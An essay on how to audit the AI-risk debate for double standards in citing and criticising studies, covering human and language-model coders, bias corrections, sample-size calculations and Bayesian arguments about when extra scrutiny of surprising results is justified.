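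Alpha can also be high when coders have opposite biases. Suppose the second coder comes from the other camp and makes the reverse errors, with 63 false objections in the welcome passages and 18 in the unwelcome ones. Both coders catch the same real objections, and in each group, the coder with more false objections records all of the other's false objections too. They then disagree on only 90 of the 2,000 passages, and alpha is 0.80, about the satisfactory level. Yet the odds ratio is 1.5 from the first coder's answers and 0.67 from the second's. An audit should therefore report each coder's odds ratio as well as alpha.

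### A team from both camps

Comparing coders in this way can reveal a bias toward one camp only if the team includes people from both. The closest precedent for such a team in the AI-risk debate is the adversarial collaboration (a joint project by people who disagree) that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. A journal version appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

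The participants hardly changed their views on the risk, but a coding team has an easier task, because its members can disagree completely about AI and still agree that a sentence casts doubt on an experiment. The project shows that people from both camps can cooperate, but it isn't evidence that they would code accurately, because they weren't asked to code.

Most of the skeptics in the project were generalist forecasters rather than domain experts, and an audit should also avoid this. If one camp's coders came from psychology departments and the other's from software companies, the two groups might code differently because of their training. Recruiting matched pairs, such as a psychology graduate from each camp, would be better.

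Coders from both camps should test the codebook on documents outside the sample and settle any disputes about its rules before coding starts. One coder from each camp should then code each passage independently. Where they differ, a coder with no stated position on AI risk can read the same redacted passage and decide, without knowing which answer came from which camp. Auditors should keep the original answers so that readers can see where the camps differed.

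Pooling the two camps' answers removes bias only if it is equally strong on both sides. It is in the example with opposite errors, so the pooled objection rate is about 13% for both kinds of result and the odds ratio is 1. Coders who know they were chosen to represent a camp may also feel they should defend it, so a mixed team needs blinding too.

### Language models as coders

Language models could do the same work much faster. Benoit (2026) writes in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* that one researcher can now analyze political texts in days for hundreds of dollars, where similar projects used to cost millions.

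The models' scores diverged from experts' judgments on issues such as decentralization, where parties leave unpopular positions out of their manifestos. Benoit considers this an interesting finding about parties, not a flaw in the method. But it is a problem for an audit, because an author may leave out a caveat for the same reason. A model needs a list of the fair objections to each study to notice that a caveat is missing, and so does a human coder who doesn't know the study.

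#### How models respond to labels

Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the Austrian statements to four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3), with each party label and without one. The Green and Freedom Party labels shifted the models' answers in the same directions as people's. But the center-left party's label, which hadn't affected people, made all four models' answers more favorable. Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the bias.

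It is less clear how much stronger the effect is in models. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report in their preprint that the Green label raised the probability of a positive rating by 46 percentage points for models and 22 for people. A more conservative calculation, which doesn't account for differences between statements, gives a shift of only 14 points for models.

In a second test, with 200 statements on mostly less divisive subjects, the labels had no consistent effect. AI risk is probably closer to immigration, because many of its best-known authors have well-known positions. The four models are more than two years old, so an auditor should repeat the experiment with the model that will do the coding.

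Redaction may also hide less from models than from people. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* reports that GPT-4 could identify a US politician's party from a single social media message with 93% accuracy, and that it outperformed human coders in all 11 countries studied. Any model used as a coder should therefore take the same guessing test as the human coders.

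Repeating a run doesn't reveal this kind of bias, because a model can be consistently wrong, as can two coders from the same camp. Llama 3.1 gave nearly identical answers in ten runs, with an alpha close to 1, but its alpha with human coders was only 0.56.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) is more reassuring. It tested three models on four datasets and found that how often a model agreed with human annotators depended mostly on how much the annotators disagreed with one another, and much less on their demographic group. But people of the same age or sex can belong to different camps, so this doesn't rule out a bias toward one camp. The finding also suggests that models will struggle with the ambiguous passages that divide human coders.

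#### How often model codes lead to wrong conclusions

A model can classify most texts correctly and still give the wrong answer to a research question. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 coding tasks from published social science. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

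A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference where the reference labels, mostly from people, showed none, or if the model's labels missed or reversed a significant difference in the reference labels. Conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and half with small ones. An audit of treatment asymmetry has the same form as these tests, because it compares how often something occurs in two groups of texts.

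The risk for an audit could be higher or lower than 31%. It ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models, and coding objections seems more like classifying ideology and framing. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest for a model. But more capable models led to fewer wrong conclusions, so newer ones may do better. Results close to the threshold for statistical significance had error rates approaching 70%, partly because a tiny change can move such a result across the threshold.

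Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between agreement among human coders and the risk of a wrong conclusion, so good agreement doesn't make it safe to hand the task to a model. Better prompts don't help much either, because prompt choice explained less than 1% of the variation that their analysis could account for.

The freedom to choose a model and prompt also makes cheating easy. By picking from the 18 models and a handful of prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences. An auditor with the same freedom could make either camp look biased. To prevent this, the auditor should register the model, prompt and settings before coding begins and report every combination tried.

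#### Correcting a model with hand-coded passages

Egami and colleagues, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), developed a correction called design-based supervised learning. The model codes every text, people code a random subsample, and the analyst uses the differences between their codes on that subsample to correct the result.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model finds objections in 10.8% of 1,000 welcome passages and 15.3% of 1,000 unwelcome ones. People then code 200 randomly chosen passages from each group. In the welcome subsample, the model records 2 more objections than the people do, so it overstates the rate by 1 percentage point. In the unwelcome subsample, it records 11 more, an overstatement of 5.5 points. Subtracting these errors from the model's rates gives 9.8% for both groups, so the odds ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.

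The full method makes a similar correction within a regression. In tests on 18 tasks, it had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should. But it depends on accurate hand coding. If the human coders see too many objections to unwelcome results, the final figure will share their bias. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses errors in the human labels. Random mistakes are easier to detect than a shared bias, because they make coders disagree.

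In tests by Baumann and colleagues, correction methods brought false positives down to the intended rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when they combined human and model labels without a correction. A small human sample will still miss many real differences, so it is a good substitute for the model only if false positives are the main concern.

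An audit of moderate size can often use people for all the coding. If 360 documents each cite five listed studies, there are 1,800 records. Two people who each spend five minutes on every record would need 300 hours in total. A model could then search for passages the auditor missed and flag codes that deserve another look.

Coders should give their own answers before they see the model's. In an experiment with 350 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that a model's suggestions didn't make people work faster but did make them more confident, which is unhelpful if a suggestion is wrong.

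#### The developers' stake in the debate

The companies that develop language models have a stake in the AI-risk debate, and some of their leaders have taken public positions in it. A company may benefit if people think AI is safe or, if it has warned of catastrophe, if they take the warning seriously. Training decisions could therefore bias a model toward either camp, even if nobody intended it.

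No one appears to have tested whether models code this debate in their developers' favor. Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that researchers can't realistically examine all of a model's training data, and so are unlikely to know what it has learned to associate with particular names. An auditor can still test the model's behavior by randomly adding the names of its developer's executives and their critics to passages and checking whether the codes change.

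The auditor should also use models from several developers and report the odds ratio from each. At least one should be an open-weight model, so that other people can download it and repeat the coding after companies withdraw their older models. Agreement among the models is only weak evidence that none is biased, because they were trained on much of the same text. Human coders who work for an AI company, or own shares in one, have a conflict of interest and should declare it.

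## Estimating the asymmetry and the sample it needs

After the coders finish, the analyst estimates selection asymmetry from the studies each document could have cited, and treatment asymmetry from the objections to the studies it did cite.

### Selection

A quick first check is to compare the number of studies that both camps cite with the permutation baseline, which a formula can approximate without any shuffling. Suppose a study has *n* citations, and one camp makes a share *p* of all the citations in the sample. If camp is irrelevant, the chance that every citation of the study comes from that camp is *p*ⁿ, and the chance that every one comes from the other camp is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In all other cases both camps cite it, so:

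chance that both camps cite the study = 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If proponents make 70% of the citations, the probability that both sides cite a study by chance alone is 0.42 for a study with two citations and 0.83 for a study with five. The counts below are invented.

| Citations per study | Studies | Chance that both camps cite it | Expected shared studies | Observed shared studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
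| 2 | 60 | 0.42 | 25 | 15 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.83 | 33 | 26 |
| **All** | **100** | | **58** | **41** |

Both camps cite 41 of the same studies, about 70% of the number expected by chance. Chance would usually produce between 50 and 67 shared studies, so the shortfall is probably real. In US policy documents, Furnas and Wang found 48% of the expected number.

The expected number of shared studies depends heavily on *p*. If proponents made 90% of the citations, a study with two citations would have an 18% chance of being cited by both camps, so a small overlap may just mean that one camp writes much more than the other. As with shuffled labels, an author's repeated citations of one study should count once.

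Overlap can also be low because the two sides write about different topics. To measure whether writers avoid unwelcome studies, the analyst therefore records each opportunity to cite a study as one row of data, as Urlings and colleagues did for bisphenol A. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* uses the same design. The researchers excluded one citation because the cited article wasn't out yet, and the citing article could include it only because the two shared authors. AI-risk auditors will often meet similar cases because writers in the field often read drafts, so an auditor should date each study from its first public version.

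The analyst then fits a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a row changes the odds of a citation:

log-odds of citing = baseline + *b* × welcome + *c* × quality + author effect + study effect

"Welcome" is 1 for a welcome study and 0 for an unwelcome one. The odds ratio for selection is *e* raised to the power *b*, and each camp has its own baseline and its own *b*. The author effect accounts for some people citing more studies of every kind, and the study effect accounts for some studies being better known than others. In the bisphenol A literature, two publications received more than 50 citations each, while 60 of the 169 received none.

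Adjusting for quality can raise or lower the estimated asymmetry. When Urlings and colleagues adjusted for study design, their proxy for quality, the odds ratio for statistically significant results fell from 1.57 to 1.48, but the odds ratio for authors' conclusions rose from 1.57 to 1.65. An analyst should report the estimates before and after the adjustment.

### Treatment

The calculation for treatment starts from four counts per camp. These are also invented.

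| | Objections to welcome results | Objections to unwelcome results | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proponents | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 3.86 | 2.1 to 7.2 |
| Skeptics | 15 of 150 (10%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 4.85 | 2.5 to 9.5 |

Each interval comes from the logarithm of the odds ratio. Its variance is roughly the sum of one divided by each of four counts: the passages with and without an objection, for welcome and for unwelcome results. For proponents, this is:

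1/20 + 1/180 + 1/30 + 1/70 = 0.103

The small counts contribute most to the uncertainty. The 20 objections to welcome results account for nearly half of it, so adding 1,000 passages without objections would hardly narrow the interval.

To combine the two camps' odds ratios, the analyst averages their logarithms and converts back, which gives the geometric mean, √(3.86 × 4.85) = 4.32. An ordinary average of 4 and 1/4 would be about 2, even though those ratios are equally strong in opposite directions and should average to 1, meaning no asymmetry. The 95% interval for the combined figure runs from 2.7 to 6.9.

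*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that even random coding errors weaken an association. If coders caught 90% of the proponents' objections and wrongly recorded one in 2% of the passages that had none, and these rates were the same whichever side the result helped, the expected odds ratio would fall from 3.86 to about 3.3.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that requires three or more imperfect codes for each passage, but no known correct codes. The coders can be people or models, and they needn't be equally accurate. Because the method is recent, an auditor should first test it on passages whose correct codes are known.

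### Many passages by one author

The interval from 2.7 to 6.9 assumes 550 independent passages. If 55 authors supplied ten passages each, the passages aren't independent, because some people object to almost everything and others to almost nothing. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients in a medical practice are identical. Measuring a second patient would then add no information, and the effective sample size would be the number of practices. The equivalent here would be the number of authors, 55.

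The within-author correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in objections that comes from differences between authors. A value of 0.1 sounds small, but with an average objection rate of 18%, it means that authors' own rates typically differ from the average by about 12 percentage points. With *m* passages per author, clustering multiplies the variance by as much as:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

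The interval for the combined odds ratio then becomes 2.3 to 8.2, and the 550 passages are worth about 290 independent ones.

This multiplier, the design effect, is 1.9 only if each author cites one kind of result. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derived a more general formula, 1 + (*S* − 1)*ρ*, for medical studies comparing two groups of patients at several centers. *S* measures how unevenly the two groups are spread across the centers. In their hypothetical study of ten centers with a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.1, the design effect was 4.28 when each center had patients from only one group, 1.48 when the mix varied a lot, and 0.91 when nearly every center had the same mix. A value below 1 means clustering makes the comparison more precise, because each center provides its own control group.

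Most authors in an audit will cite both kinds of result, so 1.9 may be too pessimistic. But Vierron and Giraudeau's formula assumes the difference between the two groups is the same at every center. In an audit, this means that authors can vary in how often they object but all have the same double standard. If some have a strong double standard and others have none, the variance goes up again. The formula is also for continuous measurements, so it is only approximate for objections.

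The safer allowance for planning is therefore 1.9. The final analysis can estimate the real uncertainty by repeatedly drawing authors at random from the sample, each with all of their data, and recalculating the odds ratio each time.

### Many passages about one study

Passages about the same study are related too, and adding authors doesn't solve this. Suppose 30 of the proponents' 100 passages on unwelcome results concern one notorious experiment, and 25 of those contain an objection. The other 70 passages contain only five objections. Without that experiment, the proponents' odds ratio falls from 3.86 to 0.69, so the apparent habit of objecting to unwelcome results came from a dispute about one study.

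*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) describes the same mistake in brain-imaging research. Researchers show volunteers a few pictures of faces and draw conclusions about faces in general, but their statistics allow for differences between volunteers and not between pictures. In simulations where the pictures varied moderately, allowing for that variation reduced the standardized effect by an average of 17% with 16 volunteers and 64 pictures. The reduction was 67% with 64 volunteers and 16 pictures, so the overconfidence was worse with more volunteers and fewer pictures.

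An audit of 300 documents that cite eight unwelcome studies provides good evidence about how a camp treats those eight studies, but weak evidence about how it treats unwelcome results in general. The treatment model, like the selection model, therefore needs a study effect, and the list of studies has to be long. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* describes an online calculator for experiments in which both the people and the items are samples. The user has to enter the share of variation that comes from each, which an auditor could estimate from a pilot.

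### Which camp is biased

The studies that help skeptics may be better or worse than the studies that help proponents, so the odds ratios of 3.86 and 4.85 don't establish that both camps have a double standard or that the skeptics' is slightly worse.

Let *P* and *S* now stand for the proponents' and skeptics' bias, and let *g* be the quality gap, meaning how much more objectionable the skeptic-friendly studies are to a fair reader. All three are in log-odds. The skeptic-friendly studies are unwelcome to proponents, so the gap raises the proponents' odds ratio and lowers the skeptics':

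*P* + *g* = ln 3.86 = 1.35

*S* − *g* = ln 4.85 = 1.58

There are two equations and three unknowns, so many answers fit.

| Quality gap *g* | Proponents' odds ratio after adjustment | Skeptics' odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 1.0 | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| 0 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| −1.58 | 18.7 | 1.0 |

The same eight counts fit both extremes, one where proponents are perfectly fair and skeptics are extremely biased, and one where the reverse is true.

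Price and Wolfers (2010) had a similar problem in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*. They found that players are called for more fouls when the referees are of a different race than when they are of the same race, but couldn't tell whether white or Black referees were responsible.

The geometric mean is 4.32 in every row because adding the two equations cancels *g*. The average bias is therefore easier to estimate than either camp's own bias, as long as both camps react to poor quality in the same way. Averaging also helps with selection. In the earlier example where everyone preferred positive results, the odds ratios were 2.25 for proponents and 0.44 for skeptics. Their geometric mean is 1, which correctly indicates no partisan bias on average.

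The auditor needs the quality benchmark to separate the camps. Suppose the benchmark gap is 0.5 against the skeptic-friendly studies, so a fair reader who objected to 10% of the proponent-friendly studies would object to about 15% of the skeptic-friendly ones. The adjusted odds ratios are then 2.3 for proponents and 8.0 for skeptics.

These figures are less certain than they look because the benchmark is itself uncertain. If the gap has a standard error of 0.3 and clustering multiplies the variance of the counts by 1.9, the intervals for the odds ratios are 0.8 to 6.7 for proponents and 2.7 to 24 for skeptics. The skeptics' odds ratio is 3.4 times the proponents', with an interval from 0.6 to 19. An accurate headline would be that the two camps together show a clear asymmetry, but that the audit doesn't establish which camp's is larger.

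### How many passages an audit needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of passages needed in each group is about:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of welcome and unwelcome results that draw an objection. Distinguishing a 5% objection rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 passages of each kind, or about 820 after multiplying by 1.9 for clustering. The table shows how quickly the required sample grows when objections are rare.

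| Objections to welcome results | Objections to unwelcome results | Passages per group if independent | Passages per group with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 150 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 370 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 820 |
| 2.4% | 4.8% | 940 | 1,800 |
| 0.6% | 1.2% | 3,900 | 7,400 |

The bottom row starts from roughly the rate of disagreement that Lamers and colleagues found in the social sciences and humanities. The row above it starts from the share of negative citations that Catalini and colleagues found in immunology.

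The earlier example of 360 documents gives 1,800 records, or 450 per group if they divide evenly between two camps and two kinds of result. That would be just enough to distinguish 5% from 10% if the passages were independent, but it is only about half the number needed with the allowance for clustering.

Taking fewer passages from each of more authors reduces the number of passages needed. With three per author, the design effect is at most 1.2, so about 520 passages per group would be enough. But if each author supplied only one kind of result, those passages would have to come from about 170 authors instead of 82, and there may not be that many skeptics who cite social science. Collecting both kinds of result from every author is the better way to reduce the sample.

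Comparing the camps takes more data than measuring their average, because the difference between two log odds ratios has twice the standard error of their average. Even if the quality gap were known to be zero, the invented table would be consistent with a skeptics' odds ratio anywhere from about a third of the proponents' to 4.5 times as large. Halving that uncertainty on the log scale would take four times as many passages.

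### Authors who cite a study only to rebut it

The treatment figure covers only the studies that authors chose to cite. A group might cite welcome studies freely but, as in the earlier example, cite an unwelcome study only when it has a rebuttal ready.

| | Welcome | Unwelcome | Unwelcome ÷ welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies cited, out of those available | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0.25 |
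| Objections, out of studies cited | 8 of 40 (20%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 4.5 |
| Objections, out of studies available | 8 of 50 (16%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 1.1 |

The odds ratio for treatment is 36, mostly because the group left out 40 unwelcome studies. If it had cited all 50 and still objected to only nine, the odds ratio would have been 0.9.

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, analyze the same problem in police records. The records include only people whom the police stopped, so a researcher can compare how often officers used force against stopped minorities and stopped white people, but not against everyone the officers saw. If officers stop minorities on weaker grounds, the comparison is misleading. Zhao and colleagues correct it by multiplying:

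overall ratio = ratio among people stopped × selection factor

The selection factor is the odds that a person the police stop belongs to a minority, divided by the same odds for a person the police encounter. In their example, minorities make up 80% of stops and 25% of encounters, so the factor is (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.25/0.75) = 12. When they reanalyzed New York's stop-and-frisk data, they found that ignoring selection might understate the effect of race on the risk of police violence by a factor of ten or more.

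The same multiplication works in the table above, where 4.5 × 0.25 is about 1.1. But police stop minorities more often, while authors cite unwelcome studies less often, so here one ratio is above 1 and the other below, and they nearly cancel. If an auditor published only the overall ratio of 1.1, a very selective group would look fair. Publishing only the treatment figure would accuse the group of the wrong fault. The audit therefore has to report selection and treatment separately, with the counts behind each.

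Selective citing can also hide a treatment asymmetry. Suppose a camp ignores the 30 weakest of 50 unwelcome studies and cites the other 20, objecting to two of them. It cites all 50 welcome studies, weak and strong, and objects to ten. The odds that it objects to a cited study are 0.44 times as high for unwelcome studies as for welcome ones, so the camp seems harder on its own evidence than on its opponents', although it may have ignored the 30 weak studies because it thought them worthless. Zhao and colleagues show that a similar reversal is possible in policing. When police discriminate against a group in both stops and use of force, a comparison among only the people stopped can suggest discrimination in the opposite direction.

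Comparing only studies of similar quality would reduce this distortion but can't remove it if authors leave studies out for reasons the benchmark doesn't capture. The auditor can still show how much the missing studies could matter. In the table, the group's objection rate for unwelcome results would be 18% if none of the 40 omitted unwelcome studies would have drawn an objection, and 98% if all of them would have. Because that range is so wide, the selection figure is more informative than the objection rate.

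### What to register and publish

Urlings and colleagues put their protocol online before collecting data. An AI-risk auditor has even more reason to do so, because the auditor makes many choices that could favor one camp. These choices allow 72 possible analyses: two lists of studies, three cutoffs for calling a result welcome, two measures of quality, two rules for objections that an author raises and then answers, and three ways to classify critics of present harms. The auditor should name one main analysis before coding starts and publish the results of all 72 afterwards.

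The registered plan should also include:

- the sampling rules, the camp question and the codebook
- the regression model, including how it handles authors and studies that appear many times
- the smallest asymmetry that would matter, and the sample needed to detect it
- what to do if a camp raises no objections to one kind of result, which makes the odds ratio zero or infinite
- the results that would count as evidence of no asymmetry

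The last item matters because an interval from 0.5 to 3 includes 1 but is also consistent with a threefold asymmetry. The auditor could decide in advance to call a camp even-handed only if the whole interval lies between 0.8 and 1.25. If a camp objected to exactly 10% of both kinds of result, the auditor would need about 1,700 independent passages of each kind to meet this standard.

If a language model does some of the coding, the plan must say how the auditor picks passages for people to check. Baumann and colleagues explain that design-based supervised learning works however biased the model is, as long as the auditor knows each passage's chance of selection and every chance is above zero. The auditor can check more of the difficult passages by giving them a higher chance, but picking them by hand would invalidate the method.

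The auditor should publish the odds ratios, the counts for each camp, every coded passage, each coder's original answers, the study list with its ratings, and the analysis code. Readers who reject one of the auditor's choices can then change it and see how the results differ. The report should give both camps' results equal prominence, including any that are too imprecise to interpret.

### Ranking individual authors

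A ranking of the worst offenders would be mostly wrong if an auditor based it on ten coded passages per author, although readers will want one and it would be easy to produce.

Suppose each of 55 authors discusses five welcome and five unwelcome results and has no double standard, objecting to 20% of each kind on average. By chance alone, about 19 of them would object to more unwelcome results than welcome ones. About six would do so by a margin of two or more, which would put them at the top of a ranking by asymmetry.

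The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Power Contours* describes as a way to predict how a test's reliability rises with more items, leads to a similar conclusion. With *m* passages per author and a within-author correlation *ρ*, the reliability of an author's objection rate is:

*mρ* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With ten passages per author and a correlation of 0.1 between passages, the reliability of an author's score is 0.53, so nearly half of the variation between authors' scores is noise. Raising the reliability to 0.9 would take 81 passages per author. These figures apply to how often an author objects overall. A double standard is harder to measure because it is the difference between two such rates, each based on half the passages.

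Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, could produce only a coarse ranking even with far more data. They graded 97 large US employers on racial discrimination, using an experiment that sent up to 1,000 fictitious job applications to each firm. They ranked one firm above another only when they were at least 80% confident in the order, because they treated a wrong ordering as four times as bad as a correct one was good. This produced three grades, with an expected correlation of 0.21 between the grades and the firms' true ranks. Adding information about each firm's industry produced four grades and raised the expected correlation to 0.32.

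Kline and colleagues also assigned names to applications at random, so a firm's preference for white applicants couldn't be due to better qualifications. In a citation audit, nobody assigns studies to essayists at random, so an essayist who objects to four unwelcome experiments may have happened to discuss four bad ones.

The auditor can show how much authors vary without naming them, for example by charting each author's score after moving it toward the average, with less reliable scores moved further. An author who objected in five of ten passages, when the average was 18%, would get an estimate of about 35% instead of 50%. Replacing names with numbers in the published file offers limited protection, because anyone can search for a quoted sentence, so the auditor should state next to the data that the individual scores are too noisy to judge any one person by. A critic who suspects a particular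 author of a double standard should read everything that author has written on the subject and quote the passages, so that the author can reply.

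## When unequal scrutiny is justified, and how to test for it

An author accused of a double standard can reply that a surprising result deserves more doubt than an expected one. Someone whose bathroom scale shows a loss of 20 pounds overnight is right to suspect the scale. Likewise, an author with good grounds for a belief has some reason to distrust a study that contradicts it, even before finding anything wrong with the method.

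### How much doubt a surprise justifies

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that people can catch an AI system's mistakes. She thinks 70% of studies on the question are sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one is right half the time.

A sound study can agree with her because both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or because both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so it agrees 82% of the time and disagrees 18%. An unsound study agrees half the time. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives:

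chance that an agreeing study is sound = (0.7 × 0.82) ÷ (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.79

chance that a disagreeing study is sound = (0.7 × 0.18) ÷ (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.46

She should therefore rate two studies with identical methods at 79% and 46%, and doing so is not unfair. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, used a Bayesian argument to show that scientists may be acting reasonably when they give higher ratings to research that agrees with their beliefs, though he also gave reasons against judging research this way. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, a paper about far-fetched treatments, similarly recommends giving plausibility an important role in evaluating research, and says people can judge plausibility from theory where direct evidence is missing.

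The gap is 34 percentage points for a reader who is 90% confident, but only 7 for one who is 60% confident. An author who uses this defense therefore has to show that the confidence was justified before the study appeared. That is difficult for claims about advanced AI, because both camps rely heavily on theory and informed people disagree about it.

### Counting the prior twice

The reader should think the disagreeing study less likely to be sound, but she should still update on it as much as she would on an agreeing one. The disagreeing study should lower her confidence in the claim from 90% to 72%, while an agreeing one should raise it to 97%. Each changes her odds by a factor of about 3.5, in opposite directions.

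This is because her prior belief (her 90% confidence before reading) has already entered the calculation. Suppose she marks the study down to 46% because it disagrees with her, and then uses 46% instead of 70% to work out how much she should learn from it. Her confidence falls only to 81%, because she has counted her prior twice, first when she marked the study down and again when she updated her confidence.

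Two people who count their priors twice can move further apart after reading the same evidence. Suppose one is 90% sure that a claim is true, the other is 90% sure that it is false, and both read one study on each side. The two studies cancel if they count their priors once, so neither person changes their view. If they count them twice, the believer's confidence in the claim rises from 90% to 95% and the disbeliever's falls from 10% to 5%.

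The studies cancel out because the example assumes that unsound studies err equally often in both directions. If flawed experiments mostly produced positive results, positive results would deserve less weight from both camps.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, argues against this kind of discounting. He starts from the principle that the order in which someone acquires evidence shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe. Suppose an undecided reader sees a study supporting a claim and then one contradicting it. If she counts the belief she formed from the first study twice against the second, she ends up 57% sure of the claim. If she sees the studies in the reverse order, she ends up 43% sure. If she counts that belief only once, she ends up 50% sure in either order.

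Kelly makes this argument against Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who ran the best-known experiment on the subject. They saw no real problem in inferring that studies supporting a well-founded expectation are "more probative than, or methodologically superior to" studies that contradict it. In the worked example, the supportive study is more likely to be sound, as they say, but it is not more probative, because both studies change the odds equally.

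#### Looking harder for flaws

Kelly defends people who look harder for flaws in a study when its conclusion is unwelcome. He imagines Cebes, a companion of Socrates who doesn't believe the soul is immortal, hearing an argument that it is. If Cebes rejects the argument merely because he already believes its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. But if his disbelief leads him to examine the argument closely and he finds a real equivocation, his objection is as good as a believer's would be.

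Nobody can check everything, so people have to decide how long to spend checking each study. Scientists spend more effort explaining anomalies than explaining results that fit their theories, and few people call that unreasonable. A close reader may also think of another explanation for the data, which weakens the support for the original one.

A person who looks for flaws on only one side will collect a biased sample of flaws. Kelly compares this to hearing about a man called Leopold from someone who passes on only unflattering stories. A listener who learns about the filtering should think better of Leopold, and someone who learns that their own scrutiny has been uneven should likewise become less confident in the beliefs it has protected. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes Kelly to be committed to the view that selective scrutiny is rational. But because he also calls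 for this loss of confidence, his position gives little support to an essayist who knows they scrutinize one side more and makes no adjustment.

Surprise also can't justify an objection that applies equally to a welcome study in the same document. A surprising result may lower the chance that an experiment is sound, but if both experiments used students, that is a problem for both or for neither. An author who doubts a result because it is surprising can give a reason that readers can check, such as "I doubt this because six other trials found the opposite." Coders should give such statements a separate code so that the analyst can see how often authors openly cite surprise as their reason.

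### Experiments that swap the result

Psychologists have tested for unequal scrutiny by giving people studies with the same method and different results. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each read two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers varied which design produced which result, so neither side's evidence was better on average.

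Both groups rated the study that supported their view as better conducted and more convincing. They also said that reading both studies had strengthened their original views. In a summary that Kelly quotes, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich observes that the students' criticisms of the opposing study were largely appropriate. A panel that checked those criticisms one at a time would have approved most of them and missed the bias, which lay in the criticisms the students failed to make of the study they agreed with.

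The finding that people rate unwelcome studies lower has held up better than the finding that their views grow stronger. Miller and colleagues (1993) found that people said their attitudes had become more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after showed no such pattern. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and found no general tendency for people to move away from unwelcome evidence. In *The Fairest Test*, a political scientist describes studies of Covid-19 misinformation in which beliefs often moved toward the evidence, even among skeptical people. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier research as a whole doesn't support claims that partisan reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. Someone who thinks poorly of an unwelcome study but still moves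 toward its conclusion behaves like the reader who goes from 90% to 72%.

Experts show the rating effect too. Michael Mahoney (1977) sent 75 reviewers for a behavioral psychology journal versions of a manuscript with the same procedure but different results. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the method about 4.2 on average when the results supported the view Mahoney expected them to hold, and 2.4 when the results contradicted it. The manuscript also contained an accidental error, which about 71% of those who read the contradictory version noticed, compared with 25% of those who read the supportive one. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but an auditor looks for this pattern, in which people mention the same flaw more often when the result is unwelcome.

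A much larger experiment found a smaller difference. Emerson and colleagues (2010) submitted two versions of an invented trial to two orthopedic journals, where 210 reviewers assessed one version each. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. Reviewers recommended publication 97% of the time for the positive version and 80% for the version with no difference. They gave the identical method a higher score in the positive version (8.2 against 7.5 out of 10) and found fewer of the planted errors there. The result may reflect the general preference for positive findings described earlier, since Emerson and colleagues weren't testing rival camps.

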